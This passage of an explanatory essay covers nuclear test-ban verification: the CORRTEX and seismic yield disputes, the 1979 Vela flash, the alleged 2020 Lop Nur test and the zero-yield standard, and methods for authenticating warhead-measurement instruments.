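The administration defended CORRTEX as a more direct and accurate measurement, but its preference was also political. The cable works only if the testing country announces an explosion in advance and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect secret tests under a complete ban. A Pentagon official who had recently left the administration wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban saw this limitation as an advantage, because work on CORRTEX would use up time. Van der Vink and Paine quote him to support their view that the verification debate was largely a delaying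 tactic. They were not neutral, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council. The former official is more persuasive because he opposed a ban himself.

Moscow preferred seismology because it wanted a complete test ban, which seismic stations could help monitor, but it accepted CORRTEX. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that his government did not want to offend Washington while seeking agreements on strategic weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapons scientists may also have welcomed a verification plan that let them keep testing.

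### The Joint Verification Experiment

By December 1987 the Soviet Union had agreed to let Americans use CORRTEX on one or two explosions at its test site. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country set off one nuclear device at its own test site while the other brought in equipment to measure the explosion. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Soviets had their own cable system, and seismic stations also recorded the explosions.

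| Nevada explosion, August 1988 | Yield |
|---|---|
| American CORRTEX measurements | About 155 and 163 kt |
| Soviet estimate from distant seismic stations | 140 kt |
| Treaty limit | 150 kt |

The two CORRTEX figures probably came from separate cables, one in the bomb's hole and one in the second hole. Washington's preferred method had apparently shown the United States breaking the treaty, while the method it called unreliable showed compliance. The Soviet news agency TASS gladly pointed this out.

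The State Department replied that the test was within the limit, and the measurements did not contradict that claim. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kt is consistent with a true yield from about 125 to 210 kt. Soviet tests that measured slightly above 150 kt deserved the same allowance.

The US government did not publish the yield measured at Semipalatinsk, although a Soviet official said his side had proposed releasing it. The Natural Resources Defense Council and a lawyers' group sued for the data without success. One later estimate based on body waves was about 112 kilotons.

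Even a single explosion could do much to settle the argument over the correction. If CORRTEX measured the yield to within a factor of 1.3, the resulting error in the magnitude expected at Semipalatinsk was only

0.75 × log 1.3 ≈ 0.09

Seismic magnitudes have some scatter of their own, but this was probably accurate enough to distinguish a correction of 0.2 from one of 0.4. In *mb Bias and Regional Magnitude and Yield*, Stead, Hartse and colleagues call the experiment the most notable source of corrections for individual test sites.

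The two countries finally exchanged calibration data in June 1988, and in 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many earlier explosions at Semipalatinsk. Van der Vink and Paine compared four of those yields with estimates from seismic waves recorded in Norway and found agreement within a factor of 1.3. The published yields were still Soviet declarations, so the joint experiment was valuable because the Americans had made their own measurement at the site.

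The experiment could not prove that every earlier Soviet test had been legal. Ifft writes that he still does not know whether the Soviets ever exceeded 150 kt, or how often the United States did so by accident. Sykes's group calculated an average of about 150 kt for the six largest Semipalatinsk tests between 1976 and 1986. Evernden and Marsh got about 175 kt for five large tests after 1978, even with the higher correction, and suggested that slightly wrong formulas or differences in the rock might explain the excess. The available methods could not confidently resolve a difference of 25 kt.

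The two explosions also did not calibrate Novaya Zemlya, where the best correction seemed to be different. Both sides knew the time and place of each explosion in advance, so the experiment did not test whether they could find a secret one.

### The 1990 protocols

The two governments wrote both methods into new verification rules, or protocols, which they signed in June 1990. Each side had to announce its tests in advance, and the other could then choose from several measures:

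| Planned yield | What the other side could do |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kt | Send inspectors to the test site |
| Above 50 kt | Measure the yield with a cable near the bomb |
| Certain specified tests | Record the explosion at three seismic stations inside the testing country |

The American stations were in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington state, so that Soviet scientists could record Nevada tests from different directions. In *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban*, Panofsky judged the protocols adequate but warned that carrying them out would cost a significant fraction of what the tests cost.

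The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 in September 1990, and it entered into force in December. The new rules got little use. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October, so the Americans never measured another one. Soviet and then Russian teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

While the two governments argued over yields, their seismologists were working together on a network to monitor a complete test ban. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, following a proposal by Sweden. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. They planned how existing national stations could send data in common formats to shared centers for every participating government to use.

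The Group tested its plans three times. In 1984 stations in 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how large it was. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, through experimental centers in Washington, Moscow, Stockholm and Canberra. A third trial began in 1995 with a single prototype data center near Washington. According to the National Research Council, that center grew out of an American seismic research center that ARPA had funded. The prototype center was already operating when governments signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and it became the model for the treaty's data center in Vienna.

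The Group could make progress without a treaty partly because its task was limited. Its members had to agree on how to record, exchange and process seismic data, and on where and when an event had occurred. They left each government to decide whether the event was a nuclear test.

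## What happens when a signal is ambiguous?

Governments sometimes have to judge an event from a single faint or flawed record. The United States had to do this after a flash of light over the southern ocean in 1979, and again after a small tremor in western China in 2020. People argued only about what had happened in 1979, but the Chinese case also raises the question of what is forbidden, because the treaty at issue bans nuclear explosions without defining the term.

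### The flash of 22 September 1979

Shortly before 1 a.m. Greenwich time on 22 September 1979, a Vela satellite recorded a double flash somewhere over the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean. The satellite, Vela 6911, was ten years old, and its sensor for electromagnetic pulses had failed. Its two optical sensors, one more sensitive than the other, still worked, and both recorded the two-peaked curve of a nuclear explosion in the air. The timing of the peaks matched a bomb of a few kilotons at most. Vela satellites had recorded such curves about forty times before, and other evidence had confirmed a nuclear test each time.

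The sensors didn't take pictures, so analysts could place the flash only within an area thousands of kilometers across. In October US intelligence agencies told the White House they had high confidence that the flash came from a small nuclear explosion. Air Force planes searched for radioactive debris for weeks and found none.

Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, then asked a panel of outside scientists to examine the evidence. Jack Ruina, an engineer who had directed ARPA in the early 1960s, led the panel, which included the physicists Garwin and Panofsky. They found that the readings from two sensors on the satellite drifted out of proportion during the second peak on 22 September. If two sensors are watching the same distant light and one is twice as sensitive as the other, it should read twice as high through both peaks.

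An object a few meters from the satellite could make its two sensors give different readings, because they would see it from noticeably different angles. In May 1980, the panel suggested that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked loose debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. Over the years the satellites had recorded many other unexplained signals, which analysts called "zoo events". The panel thought the flash was more likely one of these than a bomb, but it did not rule out a bomb.

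Many government scientists disagreed, including some at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, which had built the sensors. The meteoroid's debris would have had to reproduce both peaks of a nuclear flash, with the right shape and timing, by chance. In *The Detected Double-Flash*, Wright and De Geer (2017) re-examined the question using newly declassified documents. They point out that the panel offered no model of how an impact would produce the signal. Because solar panels covered most of the satellite, much of the debris would have flown away from the sensors' field of view. The two readings had also drifted apart during the second peak of every confirmed explosion, though later in that peak. Wright and De Geer attribute the early drift to the satellite's age, because tests after the event showed similar behavior.

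Their companion article, *Radionuclide and Hydroacoustic Evidence for a Nuclear Explosion* (2018), considers two other traces, radioactive material and underwater sound. Sound travels far in the ocean, and underwater microphones recorded a signal that the Naval Research Laboratory traced to the waters around the Prince Edward Islands, southeast of South Africa. The laboratory thought it resembled signals from French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Its reports were still classified when De Geer and Wright wrote, so they relied on letters and other papers describing the reports.

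The second trace was iodine-131 in the thyroid glands of some Australian sheep. Nuclear fission produces this isotope, and half of it decays every eight days, so the iodine could not have been left over from tests in earlier years. De Geer and Wright conclude that the sheep could have grazed under fallout from a small explosion in the southern Indian Ocean on 22 September.

The iodine-131 and the sound data would each be weak evidence alone, because iodine-131 has other sources and outsiders can't check the sound data, which is classified. But both are consistent with an explosion in the same region at about the same time as the flash, and a meteoroid striking a satellite would explain neither. The flash was probably a nuclear explosion. Nobody has established who was responsible. Suspicion has centered on Israel and South Africa, which both denied it.

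Washington had a lot to lose from a finding that Israel or South Africa had tested a nuclear device. A 1977 law called for cutting off aid to a country that newly exploded one, unless the president waived the penalty. Israel received major American aid, and six months before the flash it had signed a peace treaty with Egypt that Carter helped negotiate. The United States also wanted South Africa's cooperation in negotiations over Rhodesia and Namibia. A confirmed test by an unknown country would have been awkward too, because the Senate was considering SALT II, whose opponents already doubted American monitoring.

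None of this proves that the panel bent its findings. The odd readings were real, and the panel's members were distinguished scientists from outside the government. But the uncertainty was convenient. In February 1980, three months before the panel reported, Carter wrote in his diary of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb at sea. He did not publish the entry until 2010.

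Israel and South Africa had both joined the 1963 treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. If either caused the flash, it broke the treaty, whatever the size of the bomb. The treaty had no inspectors and no forum where a government would have to answer questions, so the dispute stayed in Washington, among people reading the same few records.

### A tremor near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly conducted nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, setting off a device in a large cavity to muffle the explosion, and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. In 2019 the United States had said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018. According to the Arms Control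 Association, DiNanno's statement was the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 test ban.

The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more and had detected all six North Korean tests. It had found nothing on 22 June 2020 that looked like a nuclear test.

Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 about 720 kilometers away, at China's test site. The CTBTO then confirmed that the station, PS23, had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Greenwich time. This was consistent with its first statement, since signals can be real but too weak to classify. The organization said it could not determine the cause with confidence from the data.

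Yeaw had no such doubt, calling the event "a singular explosion" and inconsistent with an earthquake or mining, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Mines usually fire many charges in quick succession, so he probably said "singular" to rule out a mine. In Geneva later that month, he said his government had compared the signal with those of past explosions and earthquakes, according to Financial News (2026).

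China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. The political incentive was therefore roughly the reverse of the one in 1979, when Carter's administration had good reasons not to find a test. (An incentive to make an accusation doesn't make it false.)

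### Was it an explosion?

The best public evidence that the 2020 seismic signal came from an explosion is an analysis by NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests. It found that the signal's compressional (pushing) waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion.

An earthquake sends out its waves unevenly, so a single station may lie in a direction where the shear waves are weak. NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern as an explosion, especially when only one good station has recorded them. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, said in WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the event could still have been natural. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim of a secret Chinese test.

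A larger tremor shows how much better seismologists can do with good records. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examines a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site. Its waves were about 110 times as large as those of a magnitude 2.75 event, and stations across Central Asia recorded them. The waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than like those of past Chinese tests.

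The 12-second pause is also open to interpretation. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German research institute, suggests that the first signal came from an explosion in a cavity and the second from the cavity's collapse. Its claim that the station recorded precisely this is too strong. The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events (40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E) are about 59 kilometers apart. A cavity collapses where the explosion took place, so the paper's explanation works only if at least one location is badly wrong. Such an error is quite possible for signals this weak, and NORSAR said it could not determine the position precisely. But in that case, the location is poor evidence that anything happened at the test site.

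Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings for events that routine processing had missed. The usual method detects sudden rises in the strength of the shaking. Kitov instead compared the recordings with the waveforms of 76 known events, which can reveal signals roughly ten times weaker. An event near an old one produces waves of much the same shape, so a computer can recognize the pattern even when noise nearly covers it.

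Kitov searched for events from 21 to 23 June in an area of western China and its surroundings, roughly 750 kilometers on each side. He found 30, including 12 on 22 June, while the official catalog listed only one. Twenty of the 30 took place between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most were mine blasts and other industrial explosions.

His study is more useful for estimating how many innocent events occur around a possible test than for identifying the event at 09:18, which it does not single out. No analyst had reviewed the computer's list. At ten a day, the area would have about 3,650 small events a year, and a method that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 36 false alarms. Analysts can rule out many of these by location, but only if they can locate them accurately.

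Satellite images did not help either. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared commercial images from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change in the northern tunnel area, where China had once conducted small underground tests. But Lop Nur is large, and a test inside an existing tunnel might leave nothing visible from above. They also searched earthquake databases and found only a magnitude 4.1 event some 200 kilometers away, 80 minutes after the disputed signal. This was apparently the same event that Kitov found in the official catalog.

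### How large could it have been?

Yeaw declined to estimate a yield. According to Jewish World Review, he said it was "impossible" to tell from the seismic data how big the explosion was. The public data do allow a rough range. Applied to magnitude 2.75, the Semipalatinsk formula from the yield dispute gives

log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 ≈ −2.27

or about 5 tons. The Nevada formula gives about 36 tons. Both formulas come from much larger explosions, so neither is reliable at this size. China's last declared test offers a check on which suits Lop Nur better. UC San Diego's *China earthquakes and nuclear tests* gives that explosion, in July 1996, a magnitude of 4.9 and a yield of about 1 to 5 kt. The Semipalatinsk formula predicts 4 kt and the Nevada formula about 16 kt, so the lower estimate for 2020 looks more plausible. Dando's own estimate was perhaps tens of tons.

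These figures apply only if the explosion was packed tightly in rock. If China used a cavity, the true yield was larger, by a factor that depends on the rock and the cavity's shape.

| Type of explosion | Reduction in signal | Yield if the signal looks like 5 tons | Yield if it looks like 36 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | None | 5 tons | 36 tons |
| In a long, tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 25 to 50 tons | 180 to 360 tons |
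| In a good cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 100 to 200 tons | 700 to 1,400 tons |
| In a good cavity in salt | About 70 times | 350 tons | 2,500 tons |

Experts also disagree about which row to use. Rodgers and Bermudez write that the salt lake at Lop Nur makes the site suitable for decoupling, while the Arms Control Association says China's tests there were in granite or other rock. If the rock is granite, the last row probably doesn't apply.

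The German SWP paper starts from 10 tons, assumes that decoupling reduced the signal 20 to 40 times, and gets a yield of 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that a yield this large strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical blasts in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the yield is that large only if the explosion was decoupled, and the public evidence does not show that it was. The paper also attributes the 10-ton figure to the State Department, which is hard to reconcile with Yeaw's refusal to give one.

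Without a cavity, a few tons of conventional explosive would be enough to produce a signal this size. American and Soviet scientists recorded magnitudes slightly above 3 when they fired 9-ton chemical charges in Kazakhstan in 1987. PISM (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, lists a powerful conventional explosion at Lop Nur among the events that could have been mistaken for a nuclear test.

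The US government may know more than it has published. Yeaw would not answer when a reporter asked whether there was intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear program at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the accusation seriously because secret intelligence may support it and because China has been expanding the site. PISM says that members of Congress with access to earlier intelligence assessments have not disputed them. That is some reason not to dismiss the charge, but China and scientists elsewhere can't check any evidence the US keeps secret.

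As of August, SWP still judged the evidence inconclusive. It argued that if China did not respond openly, there would be strong grounds for concluding that the event was a secret test. But a refusal is much weaker evidence than SWP suggests, because a government that has not tested might also keep foreigners away from the site to protect the other secrets it holds.

### What the treaty forbids

Even if everyone agreed that China had set off an explosion involving plutonium, they would still have to decide whether the experiment was illegal. Article I of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty commits each member not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the text doesn't define a nuclear explosion or set a minimum size.

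Negotiators deliberately left a yield limit out of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Early in the negotiations, the nuclear powers wanted to keep some very small tests. The United States proposed a limit equivalent to 4 pounds of TNT, Russia wanted 10 tons, and France wanted at least 100 tons. Setting a limit would have required agreement on the number, and many countries without nuclear weapons objected to any exception. In August 1995 France and the United States announced that they would accept a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, which became known as the "zero yield" standard. Britain and Russia followed, and China joined in 1996 after giving up its demand for an exception for peaceful explosions.

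Taken literally, zero yield would be impossible, because some atoms in a lump of plutonium are always splitting and releasing energy. The standard depends on whether a chain reaction sustains itself. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others. If each fission causes, on average, fewer than one further fission, the reaction is subcritical and dies out, and if it causes more than one, the reaction is supercritical and grows.

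Here is an illustrative case that starts with 1,000 fissions. After 50 generations, which take less than a millionth of a second in a weapon, the number of fissions per generation is

at 0.9 new fissions for each one: 1,000 × 0.9^50 ≈ 5

at 1.1 new fissions for each one: 1,000 × 1.1^50 ≈ 117,000

The second reaction crosses the line, but if it stopped there it would have released less than a thousandth of a joule. No distant instrument could tell it from the first. (Yeaw said it was "pretty obvious" that the 2020 explosion was at least supercritical. The Jewish World Review article explains the word as meaning that there was no chain reaction, which is backward.)

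The legal status of an experiment therefore has little to do with how hard it shakes the ground:

| Possible cause of the 2020 signal | Allowed under the zero-yield standard? |
|---|---|
| Earthquake | Yes |
| Mine blast or other chemical explosion | Yes, at any size |
| Subcritical experiment: explosives compress plutonium, but no self-sustaining reaction follows | Yes |
| Hydronuclear experiment: a supercritical reaction that releases very little energy | No |
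| Low-yield nuclear test | No |

A hydronuclear experiment equivalent to 4 pounds of TNT is forbidden, while a chemical blast thousands of times larger is legal. The United States has conducted 34 subcritical experiments in Nevada since 1992. China probably conducts them too, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009), so activity at Lop Nur is not by itself evidence of a violation.

A small nuclear yield may also have a harmless explanation. Designers want a warhead to be "one-point safe", meaning that if its explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a fire or a crash, it will produce practically no nuclear explosion. Michigan Public (2026) reported that China could want small tests for this purpose. Such tests can go wrong, as in 1957, when an American safety test unexpectedly yielded 500 tons. Rodgers and Bermudez raise the possibility that China had a similar accident in 2020. The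 1974 treaty came with an understanding that excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. The 1996 treaty has no such allowance, so a safety test that produced a supercritical reaction would still break the zero-yield rule, though other governments might find it less alarming than a test of a new weapon.

Experts disagree about whether governments share a definition of zero yield. In a statement from the CTBTO (2019), eminent advisers insisted that all signatories share the zero-yield understanding, and the Arms Control Association reports that the negotiating parties all understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez say there is no agreed definition, and that in practice zero yield is more a political distinction than a technical one. Both descriptions are partly right. The governments reached an understanding, but they left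 it out of the treaty and have no agreed way to test whether an experiment complies with it.

China says no test took place. It has not claimed that the treaty permits small nuclear tests. On the public record, the dispute is mainly about what happened, as it was in 1979. The missing definition would matter much more if better evidence showed that something nuclear had happened. China could then accept every measurement and still say that the experiment had been subcritical. More seismic data could not settle whether that was true. Inspectors would need to know how the plutonium had behaved, which no government wants to show a rival.

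Rodgers and Bermudez suggest one way around the problem. If the Trump administration insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement that permits very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, with open monitoring. Distant instruments could check such a limit far more easily than a complete ban, although decoupling could still make a larger test appear to be within the limit. A considerable drawback is that the agreement would allow some of the weapons development that a test ban is supposed to prevent. According to a 2012 study by the National Academies, tests between 100 tons and 1 kt can help a country validate some new weapon designs.

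### What the network can hear

The treaty's designers planned a network of 16 laboratories and 321 stations: 170 seismic stations to detect underground explosions, 11 that listen for sound in the oceans, 60 that listen for very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. Some of those 80 also measure radioactive gases such as xenon. Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but confirming from a distance that the explosion was nuclear requires detecting radioactive material.

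The planners aimed to detect explosions of 1 kt, and the network can now detect explosions of 500 tonnes anywhere in the world if nobody has tried to muffle them. At an old test site, where recordings of earlier explosions serve as patterns, it could detect explosions of a few tons or less, according to a 2020 Lawrence Livermore laboratory report quoted by the Arms Control Association. Detecting an explosion that small is still easier than proving what it was. Kitov estimates that the official catalog for the region around Lop Nur is complete only above about magnitude 4.0, and the waves of a magnitude 2.75 event are about one-eighteenth as large as those of a magnitude 4.0 event.

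The network also depends on governments to pass on its data. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

### The inspection nobody can request

The treaty provides for on-site inspection when remote evidence is not enough:

1. A member that suspects a test can ask the other country for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.
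2. Any member can request an inspection. It can use data from the network, from its own national technical means, or both, but not from espionage.
3. An Executive Council of 51 members decides within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 must vote in favor, and no country has a veto.
4. Inspectors arrive within six days of the request. They can search up to 1,000 square kilometers, in an area no more than 50 kilometers across, for up to 130 days.
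5. They can look for aftershocks, disturbed ground and radioactive gas. Drilling for debris requires another vote.

The 30-vote threshold was a compromise with China. An earlier draft required only a simple majority of 26, and China wanted inspections to be harder to approve.

None of these rules applies until the treaty enters into force, which still requires ratification by nine countries, including the United States and China. The network already operates because governments agreed to build and fund it before then, but they made no such agreement to admit inspectors, and the council that would vote on an inspection request does not exist. Signatories have a duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it takes effect, so a Chinese test would still matter legally, but this duty gives nobody the right to visit Lop Nur.

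Even with the treaty in force, the 2020 case would be difficult. The two published locations are too far apart to fit inside one inspection area, so an accuser would have to choose between them or find better evidence of where to look. Inspectors sent after DiNanno's speech would also have arrived far too late to detect the most useful gases. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the rock, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days. More than five and a half years had passed by the time of the speech, so it would have halved nearly 60 times and practically none would remain. Longer-lived debris would still be underground, but inspectors would have to drill in the right place to find it.

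### An explosion in Nevada and talks with Beijing

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site to learn how to recognize a decoupled explosion. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the experiment included radioactive tracers. Tracers can show how gas from an underground explosion seeps through rock. The article also reported that the Energy Department would use the results to check its models and refine its detection algorithms.

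The experiment may help seismologists identify a future test. It could also improve their reading of the 2020 signal, but it can't supply the second and third stations needed for a firm conclusion. A country that doubts American intentions also has to take it on trust that an underground explosion in Nevada was chemical, since the zero-yield rule applies there too. To address such doubts, President Biden's administration had earlier invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

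Beijing may have become more flexible since then. Kommersant's *WSJ* summarized a September Wall Street Journal report on confidential talks in which American officials pressed China to respond to the accusation and proposed new radiation and seismic sensors. In October, Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported that the two countries had informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories. One source said that Chinese officials had raised the idea first and that Washington was open to including test sites.

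Sensors and visits would mostly help with future disputes. For the 2020 event, China could publish recordings from its own seismic stations near Lop Nur, which might show how deep the event was or reveal aftershocks. The United States would then want to know that nobody had altered the recordings.

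## Can two rivals trust the same measuring instrument?

Seismologists can compare records from several countries, so one altered recording won't necessarily deceive them. A nuclear warhead is harder to check because its owner won't let foreign laboratories study it. The missile treaties mostly avoided this problem. Even New START's inspectors did not test whether the objects they counted were real warheads. A treaty that limited stored warheads or required their destruction would need a way to show that a sealed container held a real one.

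Radiation could show whether a container holds a nuclear warhead, because plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons. But a good detector also picks up clues to the warhead's design, which no nuclear power wants to give a rival. The inspecting side fears that someone has rigged the instrument to pass whatever is in the container, while the inspected side fears that the instrument will leak what it measures. Authentication assures the inspecting side that the readings are genuine, and certification assures the inspected side that the instrument protects its secrets.

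Certification and authentication are each fairly easy alone. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that the two conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the instrument. Inspectors who examine it after certification could add a hidden transmitter, and the inspected side could rewire the lamp that signals a pass if it keeps the instrument after authentication. Secrecy makes authentication harder, because the less an instrument displays, the less evidence inspectors have for judging whether it works.

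### The Black Sea experiment

In July 1989 American and Soviet scientists tried the simplest arrangement, in which each side used its own detectors. The Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships, and the United States said nobody could verify such a limit. To show otherwise, the Soviet government let the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, measure a live warhead aboard the cruiser Slava, off Yalta.

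The Americans placed their detector on the missile's launch tube, about 70 centimeters from the center of the warhead, and recorded gamma rays from uranium-235 and plutonium-239. A Soviet team picked up the warhead's neutrons from a helicopter as far as 76 meters away, as Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues (1990) reported in *The Black Sea Experiment*. Two other Soviet experiments missed the warhead, one because radioactivity in the ship's steel drowned out the signal. Scientists from both countries agreed that shielding could hide a warhead, so failing to detect one would not prove that a ship carried none.

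The Americans did not need to authenticate a detector they had bought themselves. The Soviets still had to worry about leaks, and they relied on a ten-minute limit, which a KGB officer enforced by standing over the scientists. Cochran (2011), who led the American team, recalls in a paper also titled *The Black Sea Experiment* that the team added setup and calibration periods and collected about 24 minutes of data.

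His team concluded that the data revealed no sensitive design information, which Russian weapons laboratories disputed. Cochran was told that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had later compared the data with a library of American warhead designs and inferred that the weapon had two stages and used highly enriched uranium. He thought the inference harmless. But the inspected side can't easily judge what a measurement will reveal, because that depends partly on what the other side's weapon designers already know.

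In 1991 both presidents pledged to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, and they did so without any joint verification.

### Information barriers and the Trilateral Initiative

An information barrier lets an instrument measure something secret but reveals only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on one from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the goal was for the two countries to place plutonium and uranium from weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring, even while the material was still in classified forms.

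The planned instrument, known as AVNG, was for plutonium. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe how it would work:

1. The inspected side places a sealed container in a shielded enclosure that blocks radio signals. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which differ between isotopes, and another counts neutrons.
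2. A very simple computer uses these data to estimate how much plutonium is present and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapons material. It has no hard drive and keeps the secret data only in memory that goes blank when the power is off.
3. The computer compares each result with an agreed threshold.
4. A one-way link carries only a pass or a fail to the display outside.
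5. If anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power and so erases the data.

The version Russian engineers eventually built required at least 2 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of no more than 0.1, according to *Reference material manufacture and certification for the AVNG*. If a container held 3.8 kilograms of plutonium-239 and 0.2 of plutonium-240 (invented figures), it would pass, with a total of 4 kilograms and a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 0.05. It would still pass if the inspected side removed 1.9 kilograms of this plutonium before the measurement, because 2.1 kilograms would remain and the ratio would be the same. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides agree on thresholds, a cheater knows exactly how much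 it can divert.

To help with authentication, the instrument also had an open mode, in which inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. The mode switches were connected to the measuring equipment only through the power supply, so the equipment should have worked the same way in both modes. Correct results in open mode were therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the instrument measured secret items correctly. The unclassified samples could not closely resemble the secret items, so a saboteur might build a circuit that detected the difference and falsified only the secret measurements.

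Secrecy also made ordinary faults hard to find. Two American prototypes had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers could see no diagnostic information, so finding the causes took a long time.

New administrations in Washington and Moscow then decided to end the initiative, "call it a success, and walk away", in the words of Shea, who had headed the IAEA's part. Work on the instrument continued with American money at a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, where Americans watched a demonstration in June 2009, more than eleven years after the experts had started work. Luke (2010) concluded in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that adversaries can design an instrument together but that this one took much too long, partly because so many of the staff changed.

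### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Britain from showing Norway anything that might help it build one. For an exercise in June 2009, they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and Britain sent the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

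Norway and the United Kingdom agreed on one design for an information barrier, and each built a copy. A green light meant that the declared material was present, and a red light meant that there was too little or none. The inspectors used the system four times and got a green light each time, according to the two countries' 2010 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*. They reported high confidence that the same object had moved through the whole dismantlement process. But they had only pretended to authenticate their equipment, and none of their measurements could show that the object had been a bomb.

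The exercise also exposed more mundane weaknesses. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken unsupervised measurements. In a second exercise in 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a British weapons site. Their hosts would not explain how the warhead container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether someone could fool the detector.

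Norway and the United Kingdom tested the barrier on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, then improved its accuracy. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to learn which version was easier to authenticate. In 2015 they still called the instrument a research tool. Their report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in those hosts for confidence in the process.

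Close allies can also disagree over authentication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a joint exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which American and British participants had confusion and friction, partly because the inspectors had not expected to justify some of their authentication tasks.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Inspectors could compare each warhead with a reference warhead, or template, instead of checking a few properties against thresholds. This would reveal missing plutonium even when the remaining amount meets the threshold, but it requires a much more detailed measurement. Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to make the comparison without recording secret information about the warhead. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge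 proofs in cryptography, which prove a statement true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a detector would count 5,000 neutrons with nothing in front of it and 1,200 behind a genuine warhead. The 1,200 is secret because it shows how much material the neutrons passed through. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) The comparison works as follows:

1. The inspected side secretly preloads two detectors with 5,000 − 1,200 = 3,800 counts each.
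2. The inspectors choose at random which detector goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the one they are checking.
3. Neutrons pass through both warheads, and the detectors add the new counts to the old ones.
4. The inspectors read the totals. If both warheads are genuine, each total is 3,800 + 1,200 = 5,000.

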